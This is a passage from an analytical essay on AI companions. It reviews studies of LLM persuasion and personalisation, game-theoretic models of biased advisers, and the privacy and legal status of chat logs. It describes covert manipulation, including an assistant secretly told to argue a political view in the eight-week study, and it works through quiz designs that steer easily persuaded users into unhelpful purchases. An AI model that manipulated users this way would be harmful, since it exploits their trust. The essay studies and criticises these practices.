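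The 64.4% figure restates the same result (1.812 ÷ 2.812). If we pair a person who debated GPT-4 with one who debated a human, and leave out pairs in which both were equally persuaded, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the remaining pairs. The figure would be 50% if GPT-4 and the human opponents were equally persuasive. It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of the people it debated. In the other conditions, debating tended to push people towards the side they were defending, so part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it prevented this shift.

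The 81.2% also combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the six facts, because it compares GPT-4 with the facts to humans without them. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than a human, and adding the facts raised its odds by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81). Neither increase is statistically significant by itself. The margin of error for adding the facts runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise, so the facts could have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

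The original article reported that the personal facts made a significant difference. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error, and wrote that this comparison alone cannot establish any extra advantage from personalisation. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2% figure as evidence for the "decisive role" of personalisation.

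### Experiments that isolate the personal information

The largest test found that personal information made AI slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised some conversations by telling the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on this information together with nine demographic and political facts, or used such data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

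Other changes made models more persuasive than personal information did. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Training that selected persuasive replies added as much for two open-source models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them were 3.5 points apart.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic message and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Most of the approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about two points,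 so they are evidence against a large gain from tailoring but don't rule out the half-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested short messages that GPT-4 wrote on four policy issues. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 points on average and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to nine facts about the reader were no more persuasive than those tailored to one. Messages tailored to false facts moved opinion by only 3.1 points, significantly less than the untailored ones.

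*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for donation appeals. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in only one of the two studies. A companion that relied on a mistaken inference about Ruth might therefore persuade her less than one that knew nothing about her.

### Advertisements matched to personality

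The best-known earlier evidence for personalisation comes from advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tailor messages to particular personalities or moral values. The messages included advertisements for phones and sneakers, and appeals for exercise and climate action. In 20 of 33 tests, people responded significantly better to messages that matched their own personality or values.

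Most of these tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one. For example, an extravert might see one advertisement written for extraverts and another written for introverts. If she preferred the first, either it appealed to her more because it matched or the second may have put her off, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

Their final experiment did compare tailored advertisements with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements around each person's most pronounced trait. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome, aimed at someone low in conscientiousness, included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" Participants said how much they would pay but didn't spend any money. People whose first advertisement was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first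 was generic. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, tailoring made no significant difference to the price people said they would pay.

### What could reconcile the results

| | What the AI knew | What the researchers measured | Gain over the same AI without the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | Odds 49% higher, not statistically significant |
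| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Change in political opinion | 0.43 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and political beliefs | Change in political opinion | None detected |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Support for a policy | None detected |
| Matz and colleagues, final experiment | One personality trait | Price people said they would pay | $117 for a trip to Rome, none detected for sneakers |

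The conflict between Salvi and Hackenburg largely disappears when the same AI is compared with and without personal information, because Salvi's estimate of the difference is so imprecise that it fits a small gain as well as a large one.

Matz and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they used a different kind of information. Teeny and Matz argued this in a published response to Hackenburg and Margetts, contrasting "simple sociodemographics" with the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. They also agreed that richer data might produce a gain. But the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which seem more useful in an argument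 than a personality score, and the gain was still under a point.

Some decisions may also leave more room for tailoring. An advertisement for Rome can offer museums to one person and nightlife to another, since the city has both, but a political argument has to defend the same policy to everyone. Matz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why tailoring worked for the trip but not for the sneakers.

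The divide between politics and shopping is not clear-cut, however. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements suited their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage persisted even when people were warned that an advertisement was targeted.

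How researchers measure persuasion may matter more than the subject. Someone can find an advertisement persuasive because she likes its style, without changing her mind about anything. Matz and colleagues found weaker effects on what people would pay than on how they rated the advertisements. Studies that measured opinions are the better guide to whether a companion could change what Ruth believes, and they found little or no gain from personal information.

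### Beating expert persuaders with facts

AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. The elite debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

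The models' main advantage was how much they could write. A typical AI reply was 294 words long and appeared almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had been given more coaching, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across humans and AI, the number of claims was closely related to how far opinions moved.

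Many of those claims could be false without anyone noticing, because the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The amount of evidence a companion offers is therefore a poor reason to trust it.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

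Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A companion could repeat its arguments before their effect wore off, but only if the subject kept coming up.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated persuasion in ordinary use. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks. People who already used another AI could import its description of them. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on any topic.

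One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those groups also had a single conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts amounted to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

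Part of the reason was that the covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the subject did come up, the covert assistant typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never received the argument roughly doubles the covert effect, but it is still only about a fifth of the open one.

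The lasting difference is probably smaller than this contrast implies. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that much of that effect would have worn off within months.

The experiment also comes close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, because the researchers secretly made the assistant worse for one group. People in this covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other participants did. Many of them never received the argument, so this is weak evidence that trust would survive more persistent manipulation. It does show that people can sense a bias without reporting less trust.

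### Why a companion might be different

None of these experiments varied whether the AI had intimate knowledge gathered over months. GPT-4 had six facts about each person in Salvi's debates, and ChatGPT had only one trait per person in the final experiment by Matz and colleagues. The assistant built by Velez and colleagues came closest, because people used it for up to three months and some imported a profile. But every group had the same opportunity to import one, so the experiment can't show whether personal knowledge made the covert arguments more effective.

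Longer experiments don't necessarily fill this gap. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes four weeks of conversations about the same topic, in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of four models. The random assignment helps to compare the models, but not to compare a model that has personal information about someone with one that doesn't. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues varied what personal information the chatbot had, but it measured willingness to take advice from a chatbot that wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.

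A companion could therefore gain more than half a point from personalisation. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person, or repeated contact, might make more difference than the traits they used. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A companion could learn little from Ruth's age and party about which argument would move her. But it could use what it knows about her mother's departure to choose which fear to bring into a decision, and use the timing of her late-night message to choose when to bring it up.

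The evidence also doesn't show that knowing a user's private life would make a companion much more persuasive. In the one experiment that counted personal facts, additional facts didn't improve persuasion, and false ones reduced it. People also volunteer much of what a persuader needs during a conversation, so a model without memory may soon catch up with one that has it. To settle this, researchers could ask long-term users to discuss a harmless question with a companion that argues for one side, and withhold the user's history from the companion for a randomly chosen half of them.

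Private information may help an AI persuade someone more by creating opportunities than by improving its arguments. Velez and colleagues' assistant had to wait for a conversation about money or work before it could mention basic income. Ruth brings up her son, her fears and her family unprompted, and she asks what she should do. A provider that wanted to influence those decisions would have opportunities every week, and could argue openly because she had asked for advice.

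Deleting the companion's memories of Ruth would remove whatever persuasive power they add, but the companion could still produce more arguments than she can check, and its provider could still decide which side it takes.

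## What a better-informed adviser can credibly tell you

Ruth can't check everything her companion tells her, so she needs another way to decide which advice to believe. People who consult doctors, lawyers and mechanics have the same problem. Philosophers have asked what evidence a layperson can gather about an adviser, and economists have asked what an adviser can get a sensible listener to believe when their goals differ.

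### Judging an expert without being one

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she may still have her own reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He considers five possible sources: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

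Ruth's companion will give her as many arguments as she likes, but much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, which means a novice can't check it. She often has to judge by how each side argues instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, especially where people pay well for a convincing manner, and a companion is quick and fluent even when it is wrong. Ruth could ask a second system for objections and see whether the first can answer them, but recognising a good answer often takes expertise, which is a common criticism of Goldman's approach.

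Ruth could also ask the second system whether it agrees. Suppose she thinks two answers are equally likely, and her companion is right about such questions 80% of the time. Its answer moves her odds to 4 to 1. If an equally reliable adviser independently reaches the same answer, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second adviser merely copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many copies she consults. Goldman shows that agreement adds nothing if the second adviser is as likely to agree with the first's mistakes as with its correct answers. Asking the same companion again in a new chat comes close to that case. Another company's model is a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text, and it is even less independent if she has imported her old companion's notes.

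Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them. The nearest equivalent for a companion is a test score. A high score on medical questions is evidence that the companion knows medicine, but not that it would tell Ruth to log off when she needs to.

Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Ruth can find out whether her provider sells subscriptions or advertising, but not how much either affects the advice. Comparing providers won't help if they all make money the same way.

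Track records may be the best evidence, because claims that a novice can't check now may become easy to check later. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. Ruth can likewise learn whether her companion was right about a school's application deadline, but not what would have happened if she had ignored its advice to stop speaking to her sister. A good record on deadlines is also little evidence that the advice about her sister is good. Even a provider that wanted to isolate her would want the deadlines to be right, because she would notice if they weren't.

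### When the adviser wants slightly more than you do

Ruth may know that her provider wants her to use the companion more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows what a listener can still learn from an adviser with a known bias like this.

Suppose Ruth asks her companion how much of an hour she should spend talking to it each evening. The amount that would do her most good, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (no time) and 1 (the full hour). The companion knows t exactly and Ruth doesn't. She wants to choose an amount, a, as close as possible to t, but the provider would like t + b, and both sides know b. For simplicity, the companion wants whatever its provider wants. The payoffs are:

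Ruth: −(a − t)²

Companion: −(a − t − b)²

If b is 0.1, the provider wants Ruth to stay six minutes longer than is good for her. She can't trust an exact figure, because if she did, the companion would recommend 36 minutes when 30 was right. If she subtracted six minutes to correct for this, it would recommend 42.

Vaguer advice can be credible. Let the companion report only whether t is "low" or "high", with the boundary at c. When Ruth hears "low", her best choice is the middle of the low range, c/2. When she hears "high", it is (1 + c)/2. The companion will report honestly on both sides of the boundary only if it has no preference between the two words exactly at the boundary. Its ideal there, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between Ruth's two choices:

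c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3, or 18 minutes. Ruth chooses 0.15 (nine minutes) when she hears "low" and 0.65 (39 minutes) when she hears "high". Suppose 12 minutes would be best for her. The provider would like 18, which is closer to nine than to 39. The companion therefore truthfully reports "low", because saying "high" would make her stay longer than even the provider wants.

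In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) put the listener's average squared error in this case at 0.0308. Without advice, Ruth would choose half an hour every time and her average squared error would be 0.0833, so hearing just "low" or "high" cuts her error by more than half. The companion would also do better if it could commit to telling the truth and have Ruth believe it, since its average loss would fall from 0.0408 to 0.01.

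The companion can give more precise advice when its interests are closer to Ruth's. Each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so at b = 0.1 there is no room for a third. At b = 0.05 there is room for three, which last 8, 20 and 32 minutes. As b grows, the low range shrinks, and it disappears at b = 0.25, which is a disagreement of 15 minutes. The companion would then report "high" whatever the truth was, so Ruth would learn nothing from it even though it is perfectly informed.

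*Signaling Games* (2007) points out that this kind of talk also fails if the adviser wants the same thing whatever the truth is. All job applicants want the highest wage, for example, so an employer learns nothing when one claims to deserve it. Likewise, if a provider wants everybody to renew their subscription, a user learns nothing when its companion recommends renewing.

### How a truthful adviser can still be selective

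Crawford and Sobel's adviser can lie without penalty. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser who must report truthfully but can choose what to investigate. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce convictions in 30% of cases, but the prosecutor can raise that to 60% by choosing a less informative one.

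A provider could do the same with a quiz. Suppose it sells a sleep course that helps 30% of users, and Ruth will buy it if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of helping her. The companion's quiz recommends the course to everyone it would help and to three in seven of the people it wouldn't. Out of 100 users, it recommends the course to 30 who would benefit and 30 who wouldn't. Ruth knows how the quiz works, so a recommendation raises her estimate from 30% to exactly 50%, and she buys. The provider sells the course to 60 of the 100 users.

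The quiz doesn't help Ruth on average, even though every result is genuine and she reasons perfectly. If nobody had bought the course, 70 people in 100 would have made the right decision. With the quiz, 40 people rightly decline and 30 rightly buy, so the total is still 70. A fully accurate quiz would have led all 100 to the right decision.

### What it is worth to know the listener

The provider could design this quiz because it knew how much evidence Ruth needed. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to find the best strategy when the adviser doesn't know what kind of listener it has. Suppose half the users will buy at 50%, as Ruth will, and the other half are more sceptical and need 75%.

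If the provider can't tell which users are easily persuaded, it has to give everyone the same quiz. The lenient quiz would convince only the easily persuaded half, so the provider would sell the course to 30% of users. A stricter quiz recommends the course to everyone it would help and to only one in seven of the others, so a recommended course has a 75% chance of helping. That is enough to convince everyone who gets a recommendation, which is 40% of users, and no single quiz does better.

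A companion that has talked to each user for months may know how much convincing each one needs. It can then give the lenient quiz to the easily persuaded and the strict one to the sceptics, and sell to 50% of users overall.

| Out of 100 users of each kind | Buy and benefit | Buy without benefiting | Total buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, same quiz for all | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sceptical users, own quiz | 30 | 10 | 40 |
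| Easily persuaded users, own quiz | 30 | 30 | 60 |

In this example, private knowledge raises the provider's sales rate by ten percentage points, far more than the gains measured in experiments on political persuasion. All the extra sales are to easily persuaded people who won't benefit. When everyone got the same quiz, the provider had to meet the sceptics' standard, which also protected the easily persuaded. A companion that knows who will settle for less evidence can remove this protection without better arguments.

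Speaking in private can make an adviser less credible, even one that knows nothing about the listener's private life. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments and theory by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a result by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons that an adviser with two listeners can in some cases be believed only when speaking to both at once, because a lie that would help the adviser with one listener would hurt it more with the other. A companion talks to each user alone, so no second listener deters it from lying.

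The provider also has to know what Ruth believes at the start. If she gave the course a 20% chance of helping her, but the provider had designed the lenient quiz for someone who gave it 30%, a recommendation would raise her estimate only to 37%, and she wouldn't buy. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor with a similar problem, who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants.

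### Unknown bias, imperfect reasoning and hidden rules

Ruth doesn't know b, and her best response depends heavily on it. At b = 0.1, she would do better to follow the companion's exact advice blindly than to distrust it. She would stay six minutes too long each evening, whereas a wary listener who gets only "low" or "high" has a typical error of more than ten minutes. Blind trust is better than no advice until b reaches about 0.29, or 17 minutes, and worse beyond that. Ruth can't tell from the advice whether the provider wants six extra minutes or 30.

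Some advice is easier to believe when the listener doesn't know whether the adviser is biased. In John Morgan and Phillip Stocken's version of the model, an unbiased adviser can convey sufficiently low values exactly despite this uncertainty. If the companion tells Ruth that ten minutes is plenty, it is advising against its provider's likely interest, so she has some reason to believe it. But a shrewd provider may give such advice to sell more. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a car salesman may frankly tell some customers not to buy, because this makes him more convincing to the others.

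Both models also assume that listeners reason perfectly. A perfect reasoner can't lose on average from the quiz, since she could always ignore it, but someone who took "recommended" to mean that the course would almost certainly help her could lose a lot. Real people do seem to follow the broad pattern. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages in laboratory games became less informative as the players' interests diverged, although the equilibrium that theorists favour didn't explain the results well.

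Tadepalli's *Bayesian Persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI. A comment on the post objects that for most real questions, nobody could list all the possible states of the world. This is a fair objection to using the 60% or the 50% as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to comparing the two, because the comparison depends only on some people needing less evidence than others.

Companions fit worst with the assumption that the listener can see how the adviser decides what to report. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies have to register the design of a trial before it starts, but Ruth sees only the result of the quiz. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines reports that may have been overridden by someone with an interest in the outcome. Suppose Ruth knows that the provider shows "recommended" in a certain share of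 cases, whatever the answers were. If that share is at most three in seven, the provider can make up for it with a stricter quiz and still sell to 60 people in 100. Above three in seven, even a perfectly accurate quiz couldn't raise her estimate to 50%, and sales would fall to zero.

A provider therefore has a commercial reason to make its rules visible and stick to them. But rules can be visible without helping the user. The original quiz was entirely open, and it didn't help Ruth. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can gain an adviser more than a committed report of this kind. In the example, no scheme, honest or dishonest, could achieve more than 60% with a rational listener.

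### Repeated advice and checkable claims

Ruth talks to her companion most nights, so the provider has future business to lose. If she pays £10 a month and would otherwise stay for another year, the provider loses £120 if she leaves. A misleading recommendation that earns it £20 is therefore profitable only if the chance that she finds out and leaves is below one in six. She would soon find out about a false deadline, but she might never find out that advice about her sister was bad. She is also less likely to leave if she is attached to the companion or would lose its memories of her.

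Concern for reputation can be enough to make an adviser honest under the right conditions. In a model by Wojciech Olszewski, the listener has some information of her own, and the adviser may be someone who always tells the truth. An adviser who cares enough about seeming to be that kind of person reveals everything. This gives Ruth a reason to trust the companion more on subjects she knows something about.

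Repetition also helps the adviser, because each time Ruth accepts or rejects a suggestion, the companion can learn how much evidence she needs. A provider that started with the same quiz for everyone could move towards a separate quiz for each user within a few months.

Claims that Ruth can verify differ from mere talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes research on advisers who can withhold information but can't lie. The best-known result of that research is that silence can reveal what an adviser is hiding. Suppose every provider has an independent test of how often its companion gives harmful advice. The safest provider publishes its score, and users then assume that the silent ones are worse than average. Silent providers whose scores are better than users assume now have a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the worst stays silent.

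The argument works only if users know that the tests exist, publication costs little and people draw the right conclusion from silence. Even then, it applies only to the evidence a provider has, not to its choice of what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds when the adviser may conceal findings, provided that the listener knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the adviser reports. A provider could therefore make only verifiable claims about its sleep course and still sell it to 60 people in 100.

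A listener can end up worse off with more advisers or better outside information if disclosing verifiable facts is a burden to the advisers, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). In that case, each adviser reveals less when it expects the listener to learn from other sources.

### Why shared interests matter more than equal knowledge

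Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that Ruth could trust her companion without knowing as much as it does. The companion always knows t exactly and Ruth never does, yet its advice can be anything from completely informative to worthless, depending on b. If b is zero, the gap in knowledge is harmless, as long as she expects the companion's words to mean something.

Giving Ruth some of the missing knowledge could even make the companion's advice worse. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that an adviser may communicate less informatively when the listener has her own source of information. One likely reason is that exaggerating is less risky for an adviser who expects the listener to correct for it. Ruth might still make better decisions with the extra source, but it doesn't make the companion more credible.

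Cleverer ways of communicating can't make up for a conflict of interest, although economists have found that longer conversations, neutral go-betweens and even messages that sometimes get lost can help. In Blume, Board and Kawamura's example with b = 0.1, a small chance of error makes the listener react less strongly to "low", so the adviser is more willing to report it. The listener learns slightly more, and her average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, the lowest any go-between could achieve. Halving the conflict of interest, b, would reduce it to 0.0159.

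Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is an important exception, because in it closer interests can lead to less information. If Ruth became keener on the sleep course and would buy it at a 40% chance of benefiting, the provider could recommend it to 75 people in 100, 45 of whom wouldn't benefit. Her preferences would be closer to the provider's, but she would be worse informed. The provider therefore still needs a reason to care about what the user wants, even if the user comes to share its wishes.

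Their example of a lobbyist shows what that would involve. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of what would be best for the public and a fixed position of the industry's. If the public interest has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobbyist does best to fund no study. It doesn't matter how extreme the industry's position is. By analogy, Ruth's provider could want her money and still be worth listening to if its earnings depended mainly on whether its advice turned out to be good for her. A flat monthly fee that she pays for as long as she feels attached doesn't meet that condition, and she can't change the terms by learning more about sleep.

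## What companies promise and what the law requires

Ruth's secrets stay private only if the company running her companion keeps them private. Users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, are now learning that a chatbot's promise of privacy can be unreliable. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one of the app's chatbots, which posed as a therapist and told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and offered its users' conversations for sale with the rest of the business.

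*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies noticed a similar contradiction. A chatbot said it would share nothing without the user's permission, but the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. The company had updated that policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer.

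Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Chat histories will move with the platform so that people can continue their conversations, but under-18s' accounts will not move. A judge still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general object to the sale, which involves more than 21 million American accounts, and that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review it.

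Some users of companion apps fear losing their companion's memories more than they fear the platform keeping them, which supports the company's argument, but the company could ask each user for consent. Instead, the contract signed in November depends on a court order moving the chats without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer has existed only since November 13 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so nobody who confided in a chatbot before then could have had grounds to trust the buyer.

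### What providers allow themselves to do

Larger companies are less likely to go bankrupt, but they also reserve broad rights. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and settings of five general chatbots as of February 23, 2026.

| Service | Trains on chats by default | Drawback or limit of opting out | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rating a reply can still release the whole conversation for training | US test on the Free and Go plans |
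| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also stops Google from saving chats for later use | Presented as ad-free |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | None stated; allowing training extends storage from 30 days to five years | Presented as ad-free |
| Grok | Yes | Rating a reply can override the choice | Presented as ad-free |
| DeepSeek | Its policy permits training; the default is unclear | DeepSeek doesn't clearly explain how to opt out | Presented as ad-free |

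All five companies also let people read some conversations, for safety or quality checks. Only Gemini shows a warning about this in the chat interface, with an instruction not to enter anything confidential. Christakis found that, across the five services, companies may keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026 over review by outside contractors. The users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

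Every company in the comparison promises in some form not to sell user data. Christakis considers these promises genuine, but a company can keep its promise and still earn money from what people confide. In OpenAI's advertising test, personalisation is on by default, and if memory is also on, the system uses past chats and stored memories to choose ads. Meta goes further, using conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its services, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, published in August 2026. Meta excludes some sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, but it isn't obvious that they cover loneliness or a failing marriage.

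Companies have expanded their collection and use of personal data since February. Axios reports that Google decided to train its AI by default on material people upload through Search, and that OpenAI introduced an optional feature that records the apps and websites a person uses. Apple, by contrast, handles requests on the user's device or on servers whose contents it says it cannot access, which limits how much it can retain about anyone.

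Christakis proposes a middle way called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled setting for subjects such as health. The provider would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising, would delete them on a strict schedule, and would keep human review to a minimum. The companion would use what it learned in this mode only within it, so it could remember Ruth's bad nights without bringing them into a conversation about work.

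### When a court wants the conversation

Police and opponents in civil cases can also seek chat records from AI companies, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Privacy policies generally allow companies to share them. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in a separate privacy suit, OpenAI argued it had informed the plaintiff, in terms she agreed to, that it might disclose her prompts to third parties.

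American law protects some conversations from such demands through privileges, the best known being attorney-client privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that this privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out his defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. The FBI found about 31 of the resulting documents when it searched his home.

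Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's policy let the company train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including the authorities. He cited the policy from February 2025. According to Christakis, until September 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only when users submitted feedback, so the point about training may be weaker than it looks, but this doesn't affect the point about disclosure.

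Other courts have protected AI conversations under a different rule, the work-product doctrine, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) describes two federal rulings in favour of people representing themselves. A Michigan court reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT does not disclose it to an opponent, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". A Texas judge protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations on June 3 (Foley, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026), and a New York court reached a similar result within days (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026).

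These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to. The federal rule for civil cases protects what a party prepares for herself. Rakoff applied a narrower standard for criminal cases, which protects only work done by lawyers or at their request. Critics of his decision compare Claude to an online word processor, which nobody thinks of as a third party. Langan and colleagues reply that models can sometimes reproduce text they trained on, and that a system with memory across sessions may be able to repeat what someone told it. On that view, a companion with a better memory is more like a person who heard the secret.

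None of the rulings would protect Ruth much. Suppose she lived in the United States and her son's father sued for custody. His lawyer would be interested in her late-night messages about failing as a mother, and she didn't write them to prepare for a lawsuit. If she had said the same things to a therapist, they would normally be privileged, although many states make exceptions in custody cases.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argues that giving AI conversations their own legal privilege would be premature under present conditions. Rakoff quotes his view that privileges rest on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client. But a company could owe such duties if the law imposed them.

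### Companies as information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who has to act in another person's interests because that person depends on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some digital companies should be fiduciaries for the information they hold about people. A patient has to tell her doctor private things and can't easily check what the doctor does with them. The law puts duties on the doctor rather than trying to make the patient as knowledgeable. Balkin thinks users are in much the same position with companies that invite their trust.

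Balkin proposes three duties. The duty of care requires a company to avoid harming users through negligence, for instance by storing their conversations insecurely. The duty of confidentiality limits whom it may tell, and the duty of loyalty forbids it to use what it knows against them. Balkin would make these duties lighter than a doctor's, because people expect online companies to earn money from data. But a company must not behave like a con man, who wins someone's trust to exploit it. He also argues that anyone who receives the data should take on the same duties, which would bind the buyer of Character.AI.

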